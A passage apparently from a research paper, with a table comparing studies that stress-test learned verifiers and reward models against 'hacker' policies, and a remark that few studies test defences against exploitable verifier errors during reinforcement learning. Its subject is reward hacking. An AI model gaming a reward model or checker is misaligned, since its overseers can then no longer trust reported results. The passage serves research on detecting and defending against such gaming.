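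| ARA | Detection of kinds of hacking left out of training | No new Hacker trained against the finished Auditor |
| Verifine | Expert labels on outputs from later policies | No trained attacker |
| Tamber and colleagues | A kind of attack left out of training | Attackers edited text instead of learning a policy |
| Hacker-fixer loops | Stronger attackers, and a fixed set of attacks against successive checkers | No policy trained on the repaired tasks |
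| Nine-round Go experiment | New adversaries, and old adversaries against new defenders | A game-playing program, not a reward model |

None of them ran the full set on a language-model verifier trained alongside a policy. The wider literature has the same gap. Of the 58 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, only seven tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.
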